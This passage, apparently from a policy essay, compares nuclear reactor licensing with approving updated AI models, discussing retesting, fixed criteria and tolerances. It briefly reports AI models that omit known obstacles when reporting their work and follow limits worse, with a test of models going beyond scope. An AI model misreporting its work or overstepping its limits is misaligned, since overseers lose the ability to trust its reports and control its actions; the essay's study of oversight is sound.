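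### Approving an updated model

The ITAAC expire once a reactor has passed them, which works for a plant that stays much the same for decades. An AI developer would return to the regulator with a changed model almost immediately.

OpenAI often treats a new model as an addition to one it has already tested. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for the two versions before it. Ten months later, the company updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 15 days after its first report on them and published a separate card for the update. An agency would need a consistent rule about which changes require a new approval.

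The version number would be a poor guide. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to improve on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, but it was worse at following limits and describing its own work. The product built around a model matters too. On September 29 OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and a test made of 40-minute tasks would reveal little about them.

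The safest rule would be to repeat every behavioral test after every change to the model. This would be impractical for a reactor, because nobody can retest a foundation each time a pipe is moved. Larkfield could rerun its 3,000 tasks in about a day, but the agency might take much longer to respond. License amendments at Vogtle typically took about six months, far longer than most of OpenAI's models stayed current in the autumn of 2026.

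The agency will also want to change its tests, since it may discover a new kind of failure after approving a model. This raises the same problem as a backfit to a reactor. Tests can need changing soon after a model's release. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests, retested Astra with them, and corrected its scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up incorrectly.

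Reactor owners need protection from new requirements because a change to a finished plant can cost millions of dollars. A developer can change a model it hosts for much less, so it has a weaker claim to protection. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the criteria for each version and apply new tests only from the next version, with an exception for urgent dangers. If the next version is weeks away, the public would not wait long for the new tests to apply. The compromise fails for published weights, because the developer can't change other people's copies.

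### Would fixed criteria stop a developer from lowering its standards?

Supporters of fixed criteria can accept all these problems and still argue that a rough number agreed in advance is better than no number. If Larkfield has promised a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, it can't decide after testing that 1 in 200 is good enough.

The history of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 supports fixing tests in advance. In September OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, partly because of how it reported its work to users. In November it released GPT-6.2, although its tests showed that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. These decisions may be consistent, since GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But outsiders can't easily check, because they don't know how much decline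 OpenAI was prepared to accept. If a license had required each model to be at least as honest about its work as the one already on sale, GPT-6.2 would have failed. OpenAI would then have had to fix the model or ask the agency to amend the license and explain why.

OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities would not have served as approval tests fixed in advance, because the company itself decides whether its safeguards are strong enough for a model that crosses one.

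On the other hand, most of the changes OpenAI described to its safety rules in the months after the Hugging Face break-in made them stricter. A license written in January 2026 would probably not have included OpenAI's safety cases for training runs or its test of whether a model goes beyond its scope. Fixed criteria should therefore be a minimum that the developer can exceed and the agency can raise. The main reason to write that minimum into a license is that a company that can tighten its own rules within weeks can loosen them just as fast.

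The minimum also needs some tolerance. GPT-6.2 for everyday conversation did better than GPT-6 Sol on a test of harmful requests that combine text and images, except for a small decline in the extremism category. A license that required improvement in every category would have kept a mostly safer model from the public. Vogtle had the same problem with the batch of coating that fell just short of the required density. Under a license, the agency would decide whether such a small decline matters and could have to explain its decision in court, whereas in 2026 OpenAI could decide alone.
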